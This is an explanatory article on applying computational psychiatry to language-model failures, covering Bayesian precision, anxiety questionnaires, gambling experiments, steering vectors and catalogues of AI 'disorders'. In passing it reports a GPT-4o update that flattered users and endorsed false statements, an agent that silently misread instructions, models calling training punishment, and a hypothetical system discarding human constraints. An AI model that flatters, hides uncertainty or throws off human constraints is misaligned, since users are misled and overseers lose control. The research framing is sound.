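# Computational psychiatry and pathological behaviour in language models

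## The basic ideas of computational psychiatry and language models

Computational psychiatry studies mental disorders in human patients, using mathematical models of inference, learning and dynamics, or machine learning on clinical data. Researchers have recently begun to apply its concepts to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these systems sometimes fail in ways that look like symptoms. A model may write the same paragraph over and over, or produce increasingly despairing messages while failing to fix a bug. Whether the resemblance is more than superficial depends on what the psychiatric concepts claim and on how a language model works.

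### What computational psychiatry tries to do

Doctors can trace shortness of breath to altered pressure gradients because they have a good theory of the heart as a pump. In *Advances in the computational understanding of mental illness*, Huys, Browning and colleagues (2020) want a similar theory of the brain, whose distinctive function they take to be computation. They think an error in computation can make someone ill even when nothing else is wrong with the brain, and that the error may stem from what the brain has processed in the past. Because such an error can be described without mentioning neurons, the same description could in principle apply to a machine.

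They also warn against simple causal explanations, since research has found contributions to mental disorder at every level from genes to society. A computational abnormality is also not necessarily an illness. For example, an imbalance in learning from good and bad outcomes can show up as pathological gambling or as persistence after setbacks, and whether it is a problem depends on the person's goals and how often their surroundings reward them.

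*AI ethics in computational psychiatry* (Wiese and Friston, 2022) lists the field's practical aims: better diagnosis, reliable forecasts of how an illness will progress and which treatment will help, new therapies, and eventually a revision of today's symptom-based diagnostic categories.

Researchers pursue these aims in two quite different ways. Those in the data-driven branch train machine-learning systems on large clinical datasets to predict outcomes such as whether a patient will respond to a drug. They don't have to assume anything about the mechanism, and they usually can't infer one from the trained system because its parameters have no clear interpretation. Predictions can still be useful without an explanation if they hold up. A prominent study in *Science*, described by the University of Cologne, tested models that predict how patients with schizophrenia respond to antipsychotic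 medication. The models were accurate within the clinical trial they were developed on but no better than chance outside it, and pooling data across trials did not help.

Theory-driven researchers start from a hypothesis about what produces behaviour and express it as equations with a few adjustable parameters. These equations usually form a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of the observable data and their hidden causes. Suppose patients and healthy volunteers choose repeatedly between two slot machines. The researcher finds the parameter values at which the model best reproduces each person's choices, checks whether the model generates realistic choices when run on the same task, and compares it with rival models. If a parameter then differs between patients and volunteers, that difference is a possible explanation of the disorder. This approach can also be combined with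 machine learning. Wiese and Friston describe feeding the fitted parameters into a classifier, which then sorts patients by interpretable quantities.

The theory-driven branch of computational psychiatry supplies the concepts that researchers apply to language models, but its record in medicine is modest. Halassa, Frank and colleagues (2025) note in *Developing algorithmic psychiatry via multi-level spanning computational models* that in successful predictive work, researchers have largely fitted a model to behaviour and then checked which parameters best separate groups of patients, without drawing strong conclusions about mechanism. The field therefore offers language model researchers precise hypotheses but only a few settled findings.

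### Faults in dynamics, learning and inference

Huys and colleagues sort theory-driven explanations into three families, based on learning, inference and dynamical processes. The families overlap, since learning and inference also unfold over time and so count as dynamical processes.

A dynamical explanation describes how the parts of a system affect each other over time. In the textbook account of a panic attack, a person notices palpitations and grows anxious, the anxiety raises arousal and breathing rate, and this causes more palpitations. Each step may be unremarkable on its own, but the problem is that they reinforce each other. The same intervention can therefore have opposite effects at different moments. For example, attending to one's breath may help a calm person but make an attack worse. Much of this work concerns attractors, which are states or cycles that a system approaches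 from a range of starting points and returns to after a small disturbance.

Reinforcement learning is the theory of how an agent learns from reward and punishment. Its explanations turn on the gap between the reward someone expected and the reward that came. In the simplest version,

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation)

where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The human example is anhedonia, the loss of pleasure and motivation that often accompanies depression. The most consistent finding, according to Huys and colleagues, is that people with more anhedonia behave as if rewards were worth less to them. Establishing this is harder than it sounds. Starting from an expectation of 0, a reward of 10 with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the expectation to 1. So does a reward that registers as only 5, if the learning rate is 0.2.

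Inference means working out hidden causes from ambiguous evidence. A system combines the present evidence with its prior, which is what it expects before taking that evidence into account, and weights each by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Either the prior or the weighting can be faulty. For example, depressed patients are less able to revise an initial belief when good news contradicts it. In *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, Shaw, Sumner and Berndt (2026) interpret many psychiatric symptoms as errors of inference, and they treat "pathological attractors" as a description of the same process in terms of dynamics. So evidence that a patient is stuck in some state does not by itself count against a fault in inference.

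### Bayes' rule

The standard for sound inference is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and evidence e, its odds form is

P(H | e) / P(not H | e) = (P(e | H) / P(e | not H)) × (P(H) / P(not H))

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. Huys and colleagues use the example of a depressed patient's belief about whether parties are enjoyable. Suppose the patient puts the odds that they are at 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20, and then has a good time at a party. If a good time is three times as likely when parties are generally enjoyable as when they aren't, the odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 0.43. A second good party that provides new evidence of the same strength raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 0.69. A patient who put the probability at only 0.25 after both parties would have updated too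 little.

An observer sees only the belief a person ends up with, not how they reached it. A patient who starts at odds of 1 to 4 and multiplies them by 3 arrives at 3 to 4, and so does a patient who starts at 1 to 2 and multiplies by only 1.5. Huys and colleagues regard this as a standing difficulty for the field, because responses in experiments reflect the result of the inference, and a difference between two people could come from the prior or from how they handle evidence. One remedy is to present many different ambiguous stimuli and look for a bias that stays constant across them. Work of this sort suggests that pessimism comes from the prior in depression and from how people accumulate evidence in anxiety. Anyone who has only a language model's answers has the same difficulty in telling the two causes apart.

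### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A German example in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) splits 12 words into 27 tokens. The text the model uses to compute these probabilities is its context, and the maximum length of that text is its context window, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens or more.

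In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 as the next token after "So long and thanks for". The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds "all" to the context and runs the computation again on the longer text, where "the" now has a probability of 0.77. It repeats this until the text ends. Everything a model writes therefore becomes part of the input for what it writes next. This creates a feedback loop even when the model is working normally, and an odd or gloomy sentence early in a reply can make similar sentences more likely.

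A neural network computes the probabilities from the context. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of computation. The layers use an operation called attention, which calculates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. Attention here means a weighted average, not the psychological capacity. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of attention heads, the components that perform this operation, which link a direct object to its verb or the word "her" to an earlier "she". The values that the network computes along the way are its activity, which changes with the context while the weights stay fixed.

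At the end, the network assigns each possible next token a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With a score u for each token and a sampling temperature T, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(u(i) / T) / (sum over all tokens j of exp(u(j) / T))

With only two tokens, A with a score of 2 and B with a score of 1, the formula gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1/T)). This is 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.73 at 1, and 0.62 at 2. Lowering the temperature strengthens the preference for A and raising it brings the probabilities closer to even, but A is more likely than B at any temperature. Temperature does not change the scores the network computes for a given context. It affects later scores only through the chosen token, which becomes part of the context.

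As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that text produced this way is generic and often repetitive. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 produces some weird sentences, because the many unlikely tokens together have enough probability to be chosen sometimes. These are ordinary engineering explanations, and a psychiatric account of repetitive or disordered text has to explain it better than they do.

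### Training and steering

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the network over enormous amounts of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B) and adjust its weights to make the actual next token at each position more probable. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82, and 0.88 gives 0.13. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including the writing of desperate people and dialogue for fictional robots.

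Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three parts. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which people or another model have chosen the better one. Reinforcement learning uses problems with answers that a program can check. Most chat models end up with a persona, the character of a helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them. If that is right, the model may still be able to fall back into the others.

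Some evidence for this view comes from activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a model's internal activity while it writes, leaving the weights unchanged. A common way to find a vector for a trait is to take the model's average activity on text that displays the trait and subtract its average activity on text that doesn't. Adding a multiple of this vector pushes the model's output towards the trait, and subtracting it pushes the output away. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the fully post-trained model. So post-training does not build these traits from scratch, though this doesn't prove that the assistant is only a selected character.

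*Story Imprinting* (2026) cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who extracted emotion vectors from stories about human characters and used them to steer an assistant's preferences. An experiment like this shows that something inside the network influences what the model does, which a questionnaire can't show. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, liken such interventions to experimental lesions in animals. Steering experiments don't establish whether the model feels anything.

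Schulz and Scheuber also offer a simple way to test whether a model's apparent state comes from its weights or its context. Unless an experimenter intervenes, a reply depends on the weights, the context and the random draw. Starting a new conversation with nothing carried over clears the context and leaves the weights unchanged. If a model has sounded hopeless for twenty turns and sounds normal in a new conversation, the earlier text was causing the hopelessness. If the hopelessness returns with no text to prompt it, it probably comes from the weights. Psychiatrists cannot do this with a patient. Some systems keep notes from earlier conversations in memory files, which are also context, so the test works only if these are not carried over.

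### The failures in question

Four kinds of failure invite the comparison with mental disorder:

- False statements: a model asserts something untrue, and may hold to it after a user has supplied the correct answer.
- Looping: a model repeats the same text or the same reasoning steps without making progress.
- Distress spirals: a model's expressions of frustration, despair or self-criticism mount over several turns. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* mentions assistants that express distress when they get stuck.
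- Persona collapse: a model loses its trained character, gradually or all at once. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, cites the brief period when xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes identified itself as "MechaHitler".

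## When a psychiatric term explains a model failure and when it only names it

Calling a chatbot "depressed" can mean three things. It can mean that the output resembles a symptom, reading like something a depressed person might write. It can mean that the model performs the same computation found in the disorder, for instance by giving good news too little weight when it revises an estimate. Or it can mean that the model has depression. People easily confuse these claims, which need very different evidence.

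Transcripts can establish only a resemblance between a model's behaviour and a psychiatric disorder. A novelist can write a convincing monologue for a despairing character without despairing, and language models have learned from a great deal of such writing. Showing that a model has a disorder would require a standard for how the model ought to work, by which its computation could be called dysfunctional. Psychiatric diagnoses usually also require distress or impairment in a person's life, and neither has an obvious equivalent in a language model. Most of the scientific interest therefore lies in the claim about shared computation.

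### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr held that fully understanding any system that processes information requires describing it at three levels. The goal level covers what problem the system solves. The algorithm level covers how it represents the problem and what steps it takes. The physical level covers what carries out those steps. For example, a mechanical cash register and a phone can share the goal of adding numbers, but their algorithms differ because the register works with decimal digits and the phone with binary ones, and they differ physically because the register uses gears and the phone uses a chip.

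In computational psychiatry, two systems perform the same computation if they have the same goal and algorithm, even if they differ physically. A language model could therefore perform the same computation as a brain despite having no dopamine, but matching behaviour alone wouldn't show that it does.

Take compulsive gambling. Suppose a slot machine pays back three times the stake with a probability of 0.3. A $10 bet then gains $20 or loses $10, and costs $1 on average. A gambler revises an expectation V after every round using the reinforcement learning rule, but with a learning rate only half as large after disappointments as after pleasant surprises. V stops drifting when the upward and downward corrections balance:

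0.3 × α × (20 − V) = 0.7 × (α / 2) × (V + 10)

This gives V ≈ 3.85. The gambler comes to expect a gain of almost $4 a round from a machine that takes $1, and keeps playing. An identical betting record could come from a gambler who knows the odds and plays for the excitement, or from a language model that bets this way because its training text contains many stories in which gamblers raise the stakes after a loss.

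The goal level poses a further problem for language models, because winning money is not part of the pretraining goal. The network may still compute expected winnings as a step in predicting what a gambler would do next, but a researcher has to show that it does.

### Four tests for an explanation

A psychiatric account of a model failure does more than name it to the extent that it passes four tests:

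- Mapping: each term of the theory corresponds to something measurable in the model. In the gambling example, a researcher would have to say what plays the part of the learning rate in a model whose weights stay fixed throughout the game.
- Prediction: the mapping predicts something that nobody has yet observed. If a model gambles because it overestimates its winnings, it should also forecast them too high when someone asks, and it should stop once it has the correct odds.
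- Intervention: changing the mapped quantity changes the failure, and an equally large change to something unrelated does not.
- Comparison: the account does better than a plain machine-learning one, for example that the model is imitating human writing, continuing a pattern in its context or following its instructions.

The comparison test is the easiest to forget. Language models imitate, continue patterns and follow instructions, so explanations based on these behaviours start out more plausible than any borrowed from psychiatry.

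### Anxiety questionnaires

The simplest way to look for a disorder in a model is to give it a questionnaire. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the 20 items of a standard questionnaire on current anxiety, such as "I am tense". Totals range from 20 to 80, and in people 45 or more counts as high anxiety. GPT-4 scored 30.8 on average with no other text in its context. The average rose to 67.8 when they placed a first-person account of a traumatic experience, about 300 words long, before each item. It fell to 44.4 when they added a relaxation exercise after the account.

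Two control texts had weaker effects. An essay on two-chamber legislatures raised the anxiety score less than any of the trauma accounts did, and an extract from a vacuum cleaner manual lowered it less than the relaxation exercises did. So the emotional content mattered, not just the presence of extra text. But the experimenters sent every item as a separate request with the trauma account attached, and the score was low without the account, so the elevated anxiety came from the context. A model could produce the same scores simply by answering as the narrator of the preceding text would.

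Ben-Zion and colleagues call the term "anxiety" metaphorical. They also cite earlier work in which anxiety-inducing prompts made models' answers more biased. The prediction test requires a further effect of this kind, but in their own experiment they measured only questionnaire scores.

The framing of a conversation can matter as much as the text in it. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) addressed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. Scores on an anxiety questionnaire reached a level that would count as moderate or severe in a person in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist, 96% with a therapist in the style of cognitive therapy, and none with a neutral therapist or one who kept firm boundaries. Showing the whole questionnaire at once instead of one question at a time also cut one ChatGPT configuration's score from 12 out of 21 to 0. ChatGPT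 and Grok often recognised the complete questionnaires and then gave healthy answers. Claude refused to play the client.

In the same experiments, however, the three models kept describing their training as a source of punishment and constraint, even after the researchers removed the conversation history. Similar themes appeared in a performance review with no therapist. Khadangi and colleagues describe this as a reproducible pattern of output and make no claim about suffering or about a specific representation inside the models. The pattern still needs an explanation, and one possibility is that post-training made the models likely to talk about training this way.

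### Whether the questionnaires are valid

A questionnaire is useful if its scores predict something beyond the answers themselves. *MindShift* (2025) defends using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire, on language models. When prompts gave large models a particular psychological bias, scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. Answers to items on the same scale were also about as consistent as they are in people. This is good evidence that the models understand the items and can answer consistently in character, but it isn't evidence that the scores predict what a model will do in other tasks.

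Earlier questionnaires could have failed because they asked models about human traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, instead wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the resulting scales were highly consistent. Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended responses from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The average correlation between how models described themselves and how people rated them was 0.09. It was −0.14 for caution, the trait people rated most reliably. Only wordiness showed some agreement, at 0.40, and with 25 models that estimate is very uncertain.

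Broad traits may be the problem, since they predict specific behaviour poorly in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task and then gave them the task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.40 across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (agreeing with others against the evidence), which is similar to the figure for people. Standard personality questions predicted almost nothing. When the task came in a new conversation, the correlation collapsed for sycophancy but survived for honesty, so part of what looks like self-knowledge is a model staying consistent with answers still in its context.

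None of these studies compares scores on a clinical anxiety scale with anxious behaviour, but they give good reason not to assume that the two are connected. A high anxiety score shows that a model produces anxious answers in that context. Any claim that it shows more requires measuring the further effect.

### Models that gamble

Researchers can avoid relying on self-report by watching what a model does. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play the slot machine described above, starting with $100. The models could stop at any time, and the best policy was to stop immediately. Every bet was $10 in one version, while in the other the model chose a stake between $5 and $100 each round. The models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1% of games with fixed bets and in 5% to 72% when they chose the stake. After a single loss, models that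 chose their own stakes increased the share of their remaining money that they bet by 58%. With fixed bets, that share rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk.

A player allowed to bet $100 can lose everything faster, so Lee and colleagues ran a test in three models that gave both groups the same maximum bet. One group staked that amount every round, while the other chose any stake up to it. The group with the choice still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points. Longer play on a losing machine does not fully explain the difference, because the gap remained when both groups had wagered the same total.

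A further experiment with the small model Llama 3.1 8B narrowed down the cause. The bankruptcy rate was 2% when the experimenters set a $70 stake, 5% when the model picked one stake and had to keep it, and 85% when the model could pick again every round. Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from choosing a new stake after a loss, which is when human gamblers chase their losses. In a separate investment game, prompts that had models set their own profit target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and models often raised the target during play.

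These results show much more than a questionnaire score would. The researchers looked for loss-chasing and shifting goals because both are part of the clinical description of gambling, and they found both. They also tested some simpler explanations. When they showed a model an example game in which the player escalates their bets, bankruptcy increased in only one of six comparisons, so copying an example in the context explains little. The models could still be imitating gambling stories from pretraining, which an example in the prompt can't test. Telling the models to maximise expected value reduced the gap between free and fixed betting, so instructions also mattered.

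Lee and colleagues also studied the internal activity of Llama and Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. Activity just before a bet partly predicted how aggressively the model would bet, but adding the direction used for this prediction to the model's activity left the bets unchanged. They then built a second direction from the difference in activity between unusually high and unusually low bets. Adding this one raised the stakes and removing it lowered them, while random directions of the same size had less effect. The first direction's failure to change the bets is a good reason to use the intervention test, since a signal can predict a behaviour without helping to cause it.

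The intervention lets the experimenters control the size of the bet, but it doesn't show why the model bets that way. They defined the direction by high and low bets, so it doesn't correspond to a term in a theory of addiction, such as an exaggerated response to reward or slow learning from losses. The mapping test is therefore unresolved. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour, not craving, withdrawal or suffering. Their evidence for that description is strong, but it doesn't show that the models and human gamblers share an algorithm.

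### A psychiatrist's assessment of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) includes an outside psychiatrist's assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview. The psychiatrist talked with an early version of the model for about 20 hours, in blocks of four to six hours, each within one context window. The assessment was psychodynamic, meaning that the psychiatrist looked for hidden conflicts and for defences, the habits by which people avoid uncomfortable feelings. The psychiatrist saw no sign of psychosis and described the model as having a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", with good self-control, exaggerated worry and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth.

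The psychiatrist also wrote 400 prompts meant to provoke one of eight defences, such as denial or excessive intellectualising, and 75 control prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the responses using a clinical guide. It found a defence in 2% of Mythos Preview's responses, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4 and 4% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic calls the assessments exploratory and says that the psychodynamic concepts are not evidence that the model has the same underlying processes as people. The interviews document a resemblance and also yielded predictions, for instance that the model would be mildly rigid instead of adapting to every user. Those predictions are vague but testable, and a good next step would be to test them on conversations the psychiatrist had not seen. No one has yet identified anything measurable inside the model that corresponds to a "neurotic organization."

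Training is also a simpler explanation for much of what the psychiatrist heard. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare, conducted 259 interviews with versions of the same model. In a summary that Anthropic also published, Eleos reported that the model's behaviour and stated beliefs closely follow the part of Claude's constitution about Claude's nature. Anthropic wrote the constitution to describe how its models should behave, and uses it in training. A model that has learned to sound reflective and settled would do well in a clinical interview and on a test of defensiveness. Eleos also found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it chose. The model stated a preference for creative and complex tasks but did not pick them over concrete and simple ones.

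The judge that scored the 475 prompts came from the same family as the models under test, which is a separate weakness. Contreras found that models' descriptions of their own helpfulness agreed much better with other models' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). It would help to have clinicians score a sample of responses without knowing which model wrote them.

### Classifying disorders of AI

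Some researchers have proposed catalogues of AI disorders. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) adapts the medical case report to language models and presents 20 cases in five categories, which are meant to reflect causes instead of symptoms. One category covers the side effects of post-training on human preferences, and another covers instructions that override a model's usual behaviour. There is good reason to sort by cause, because the same symptom can need different repairs. One model may state falsehoods because its training data were wrong, and another because it was instructed to answer everything.

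Researchers haven't established most of the causes. Eight of the 20 cases come from the self-reports of a single AI agent, Hazel_OC, on a social platform. In one of them, the agent received 76 ambiguous instructions over 30 days and never asked for clarification, although it interpreted only 54% of them correctly. Jeong calls this Clarification Aversion Syndrome and attributes it to post-training that penalises signs of uncertainty, but no experiment has tested this by varying the training. Jeong grades the evidence and acknowledges that only one case rests on a fully controlled experiment, that no other group has replicated any of the cases, and that several of Hazel_OC's syndromes may be aspects of one pattern.

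In the controlled experiment, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds without special instructions. When Jeong told one to "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other never to lose, cooperation dropped to about 20%. Jeong calls this Shell-Induced Behavioral Override, where the "shell" is a model's instructions and surroundings. The effect is large and the design is clean, but the result can be described plainly as models following their instructions, and the new name adds no predictions to that description. More interestingly, Jeong found that instructions had less effect in games with many possible moves, and hardly any in chess. That might lead to a useful theory of when instructions override a model's usual behaviour, but the theory wouldn't have to be psychiatric.

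Watson and Hessami's *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) is a larger catalogue, with 32 dysfunctions on seven axes. It sorts the dysfunctions by how the system behaves, not by their technical source. Watson and Hessami drew up the list from published research and reported incidents, and stress that the comparison with mental illness is an analogy. Some entries are new names for familiar failures. "Synthetic Confabulation" is what engineers call hallucination, and "Obsessive-Computational Disorder" is a model stuck in repetitive reasoning. Others are mainly warnings about future systems, such as one that discards human constraints as obsolete. The catalogue includes possible causes for its entries, but naming a failure and suggesting a plausible cause doesn't meet any of the four tests.

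A reasonable defence of both works is that people need a shared vocabulary before they know the causes. Jeong's example is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after the model had begun to flatter users and endorse false statements. Commentators called this sycophancy, an alignment failure, reward hacking or over-optimisation. Without an agreed description, it was hard to compare the incident with others or to check whether other models had a milder form of the same problem. AIDS is a strong precedent from medicine. Doctors first recognised it from a cluster of reports of unusual infections in previously healthy young men, and researchers identified the virus only later.

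Those early reports were useful because they described the patients and their infections precisely enough for other doctors to recognise similar cases. Precise descriptions of language model failures are useful for the same reason. Terms such as "delusion" or "aversion" suggest a mechanism that nobody has demonstrated, and can lead people to look for the wrong remedy. M-CARE avoids this problem by providing a standard format that records the model, its instructions, its behaviour and the strength of the evidence. For example, another researcher can look for an agent that asks no questions across 76 ambiguous instructions, whatever the condition is called.

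## Aberrant precision and the weight given to evidence

Aberrant precision is a leading computational explanation of psychosis. It occurs when a prior or a piece of evidence is given more or less weight than its reliability warrants. The idea seems applicable to language models because they also combine two sources, what they learned in training and what their context contains. To apply it properly, researchers have to find something in a model that plays the same role as precision.

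### The precision formula

Suppose that a prior and a piece of evidence about the same quantity both follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. The prior has mean m and precision P, and the evidence has value x and precision E. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior mean = (P × m + E × x) / (P + E)

The posterior is the belief after taking the evidence into account, and its precision is P + E. For a prior mean of 0 and evidence of 10, the posterior mean is (4 × 0 + 1 × 10) / 5 = 2 if the prior has precision 4 and the evidence has precision 1. If the precisions are swapped, it is (1 × 0 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 8.

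To show that precision is aberrant, a researcher has to measure both the weight a system gives a source and how reliable that source is. Suppose someone expects a temperature of 0 degrees because of a forecast, and a thermometer reads 10. An estimate of 2 is right if the forecast is good and the thermometer is unreliable, but badly wrong if the thermometer is the better guide.

Only the ratio of the precisions affects the mean. Precisions of 8 and 2 also give a mean of 2, so an estimate that stays too close to the prior could come from an overly strong prior or from too little trust in the evidence. The posterior's precision does differ (10 instead of 5), but asking people how sure they are does not measure it directly. Shaw and colleagues distinguish precision, the estimated reliability of the errors in a system's predictions, from confidence as a judgement about one's own decisions.

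The same formula can take the form of a learning rule:

posterior mean = m + (E / (P + E)) × (x − m)

The learning rate is 0.2 in the first example and 0.8 in the second. A strong prior therefore acts like slow learning.

### Whether priors in psychosis are too strong or too weak

According to the strong-prior theory, people hallucinate when they give their expectations, or priors, too much weight relative to their senses. *Errors or Adaptations?*, a critical review of this way of thinking, describes a well-known demonstration in which people were led to expect the song "White Christmas" and some reported hearing it when only white noise was played. In a more controlled version, a picture repeatedly accompanies a faint tone until participants sometimes report the tone when only the picture appears. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* notes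 that, in several samples, hallucination-prone people relied more heavily on priors learned in such tasks. Other studies suggest that these people generally expect to hear speech in noise but aren't unusually affected by the experimenter's cues, so researchers who agree that a prior is too strong may disagree about which one.

The weak-prior theory rests partly on evidence from visual illusions. Many illusions work because the brain applies an expectation that happens to be false, and people with psychosis are less susceptible to some of them. A brain imaging study that Shaw and colleagues describe also fits the theory. In people with schizophrenia, connections from the frontal cortex back to the visual cortex, which are thought to carry predictions, were weaker than in healthy volunteers and did not strengthen when the stimuli became predictable.

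Separating levels of processing could reconcile these findings. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* reports that psychosis-prone people clung to their initial beliefs in a task where every piece of evidence was easy to see, so their difficulty was in revising beliefs, not in perceiving the evidence. *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures* finds that such people relied more on explicit cues and that their own recent history influenced their perception differently. It concludes that psychosis does not fit on a single scale from weak to strong priors, and that perceptual priors may be weak while higher-level beliefs are too strong. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any result is compatible with it unless researchers say beforehand which level a task engages.

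The modelling study *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* represents a strong prior as a low learning rate, but simulated observers who learned slowly failed its criteria for a model of hallucinations. An initial bias towards hearing things did not meet the criteria either, because an observer who learns normally would lose the bias during the experiment, and patients don't.

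People seem to form delusions by changing their beliefs too readily, then keep them by changing their beliefs too little. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* describes how recent theories use aberrant precision to explain why delusions form. If the brain treats minor mismatches between expectation and experience as highly reliable, coincidences start to seem in need of explanation. A belief that explains them may then become so precise that contrary evidence hardly changes it. The next section covers theories of relaxed beliefs, which start from the same formula.

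### Dopamine and gain

The proposed biological basis for precision is gain, which is how steeply a neuron's output rises with its input. If the neurons that signal prediction errors have higher gain, the same error changes beliefs more, as a larger E does in the formula. Dopamine regulates gain. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) cite network models in which higher gain makes signals easier to distinguish from noise but can also produce false alarms.

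Higher dopamine activity is associated with vulnerability to hallucinations, and drugs that block dopamine can reduce the voices patients hear. *Frontal–striatal–thalamic circuit dysfunction and inferential processing between internal representations and external events* traces the problem to a circuit in which the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, adjusts how much weight information gets by marking some of it as important. When the circuit malfunctions, trivial events may seem significant. But dopamine acts through five types of receptor and has different effects in different brain regions, so researchers can't infer a patient's precision from a dopamine level. De Boer and colleagues also warn against treating its relation to psychosis as a simple trade-off.

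### How models weigh conflicting sources

Some language models weigh sources roughly as the formula requires. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) had nine models estimate quantities such as the ratio of two line lengths, with earlier trials in the context to supply a prior. In one experiment, Llama-4 Maverick's estimates leaned towards the middle of the range, as people's do. Ma and colleagues then blurred the images or provided a longer history, either of which should increase the weight of the prior. More accurate models generally shifted further towards consistently Bayesian behaviour.

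GPT-5 Mini was an exception. It could work out distances in a maze almost perfectly from a written description, but much less well from a picture. When it had both, it put too much weight on the picture, which it should have nearly ignored. A test of accuracy on text alone would have missed this mismatch between weight and reliability.

Another experiment separates the strength of evidence from the weight a model gives it. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small models questions with a passage and an image that supported different answers. A passage might describe a gray sky while the photograph showed a blue one. They measured each model's preference between the two answers with no evidence, with the passage alone and with the image alone. They then tried to predict its preference when it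 had both:

preference = a × text evidence + b × image evidence + prior

All the quantities are log odds, so this is Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights. If a and b are both 1, each source counts as much in combination as it does alone.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to cases in which they had damaged at most one source, by blurring the image or replacing words in the passage. They then predicted cases with both sources damaged. The formula accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth. Setting both weights to 1 gave clearly worse predictions, and so did assuming that a model follows whichever source gives it stronger evidence. The fitted weights worked almost as well for new kinds of damage, such as blacking out parts of the image.

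On questions about photographs of real-world scenes, one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, gave text only about two-thirds of the weight it gave images. The text still contributed 1.94 times as much as the image, because the text evidence was on average 2.88 times as strong. An observer who saw only the answers, and could not separate the strength of the evidence from its weight, might diagnose excessive trust in text even though the model favoured images.

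These fitted weights are the closest match so far to aberrant precision in the psychiatric sense, because the experiment provides a standard for what the weights should be. However, they describe the models' answers and do not identify anything inside the network. Barua and colleagues did not vary the models' prior beliefs independently, so the results provide little evidence about how models weigh trained knowledge against new evidence.

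### Sampling temperature

De Boer and colleagues compare dopamine's effect on gain with sampling temperature, because raising the temperature makes output more varied and more prone to error. They call the analogy "functional rather than mechanistic", because temperature is a single number and dopamine is part of a complicated biological system. But temperature is a poor match for precision even as a functional analogy.

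Suppose the context states that Paris is in England and a user asks where Paris is. Say that the model's training favours "France" by 3 units of log-odds, and the context favours "England" by 2. The network combines the two before the program applies the temperature T, so the log-odds in favour of "France" are

(3 − 2) / T

This is positive at every temperature, so "France" remains the more likely answer. Now suppose the model gave the context twice as much weight. At a temperature of 1, the log-odds would be 3 − 4 = −1. If these are the only two answers, the probability of "France" would fall from 0.73 to 0.27, and "England" would become the more likely answer. Unlike a change in temperature, a change in precision can therefore reverse the order of the answers.

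Similarly, in the Gaussian example, applying a temperature T to the posterior with mean 2 and precision 5 leaves the mean at 2 and changes the precision to 5 / T. So temperature changes how widely the answers scatter around a conclusion but not how the prior and evidence contributed to it. In psychological models of choice, temperature corresponds to how randomly a person picks among options they have already valued.

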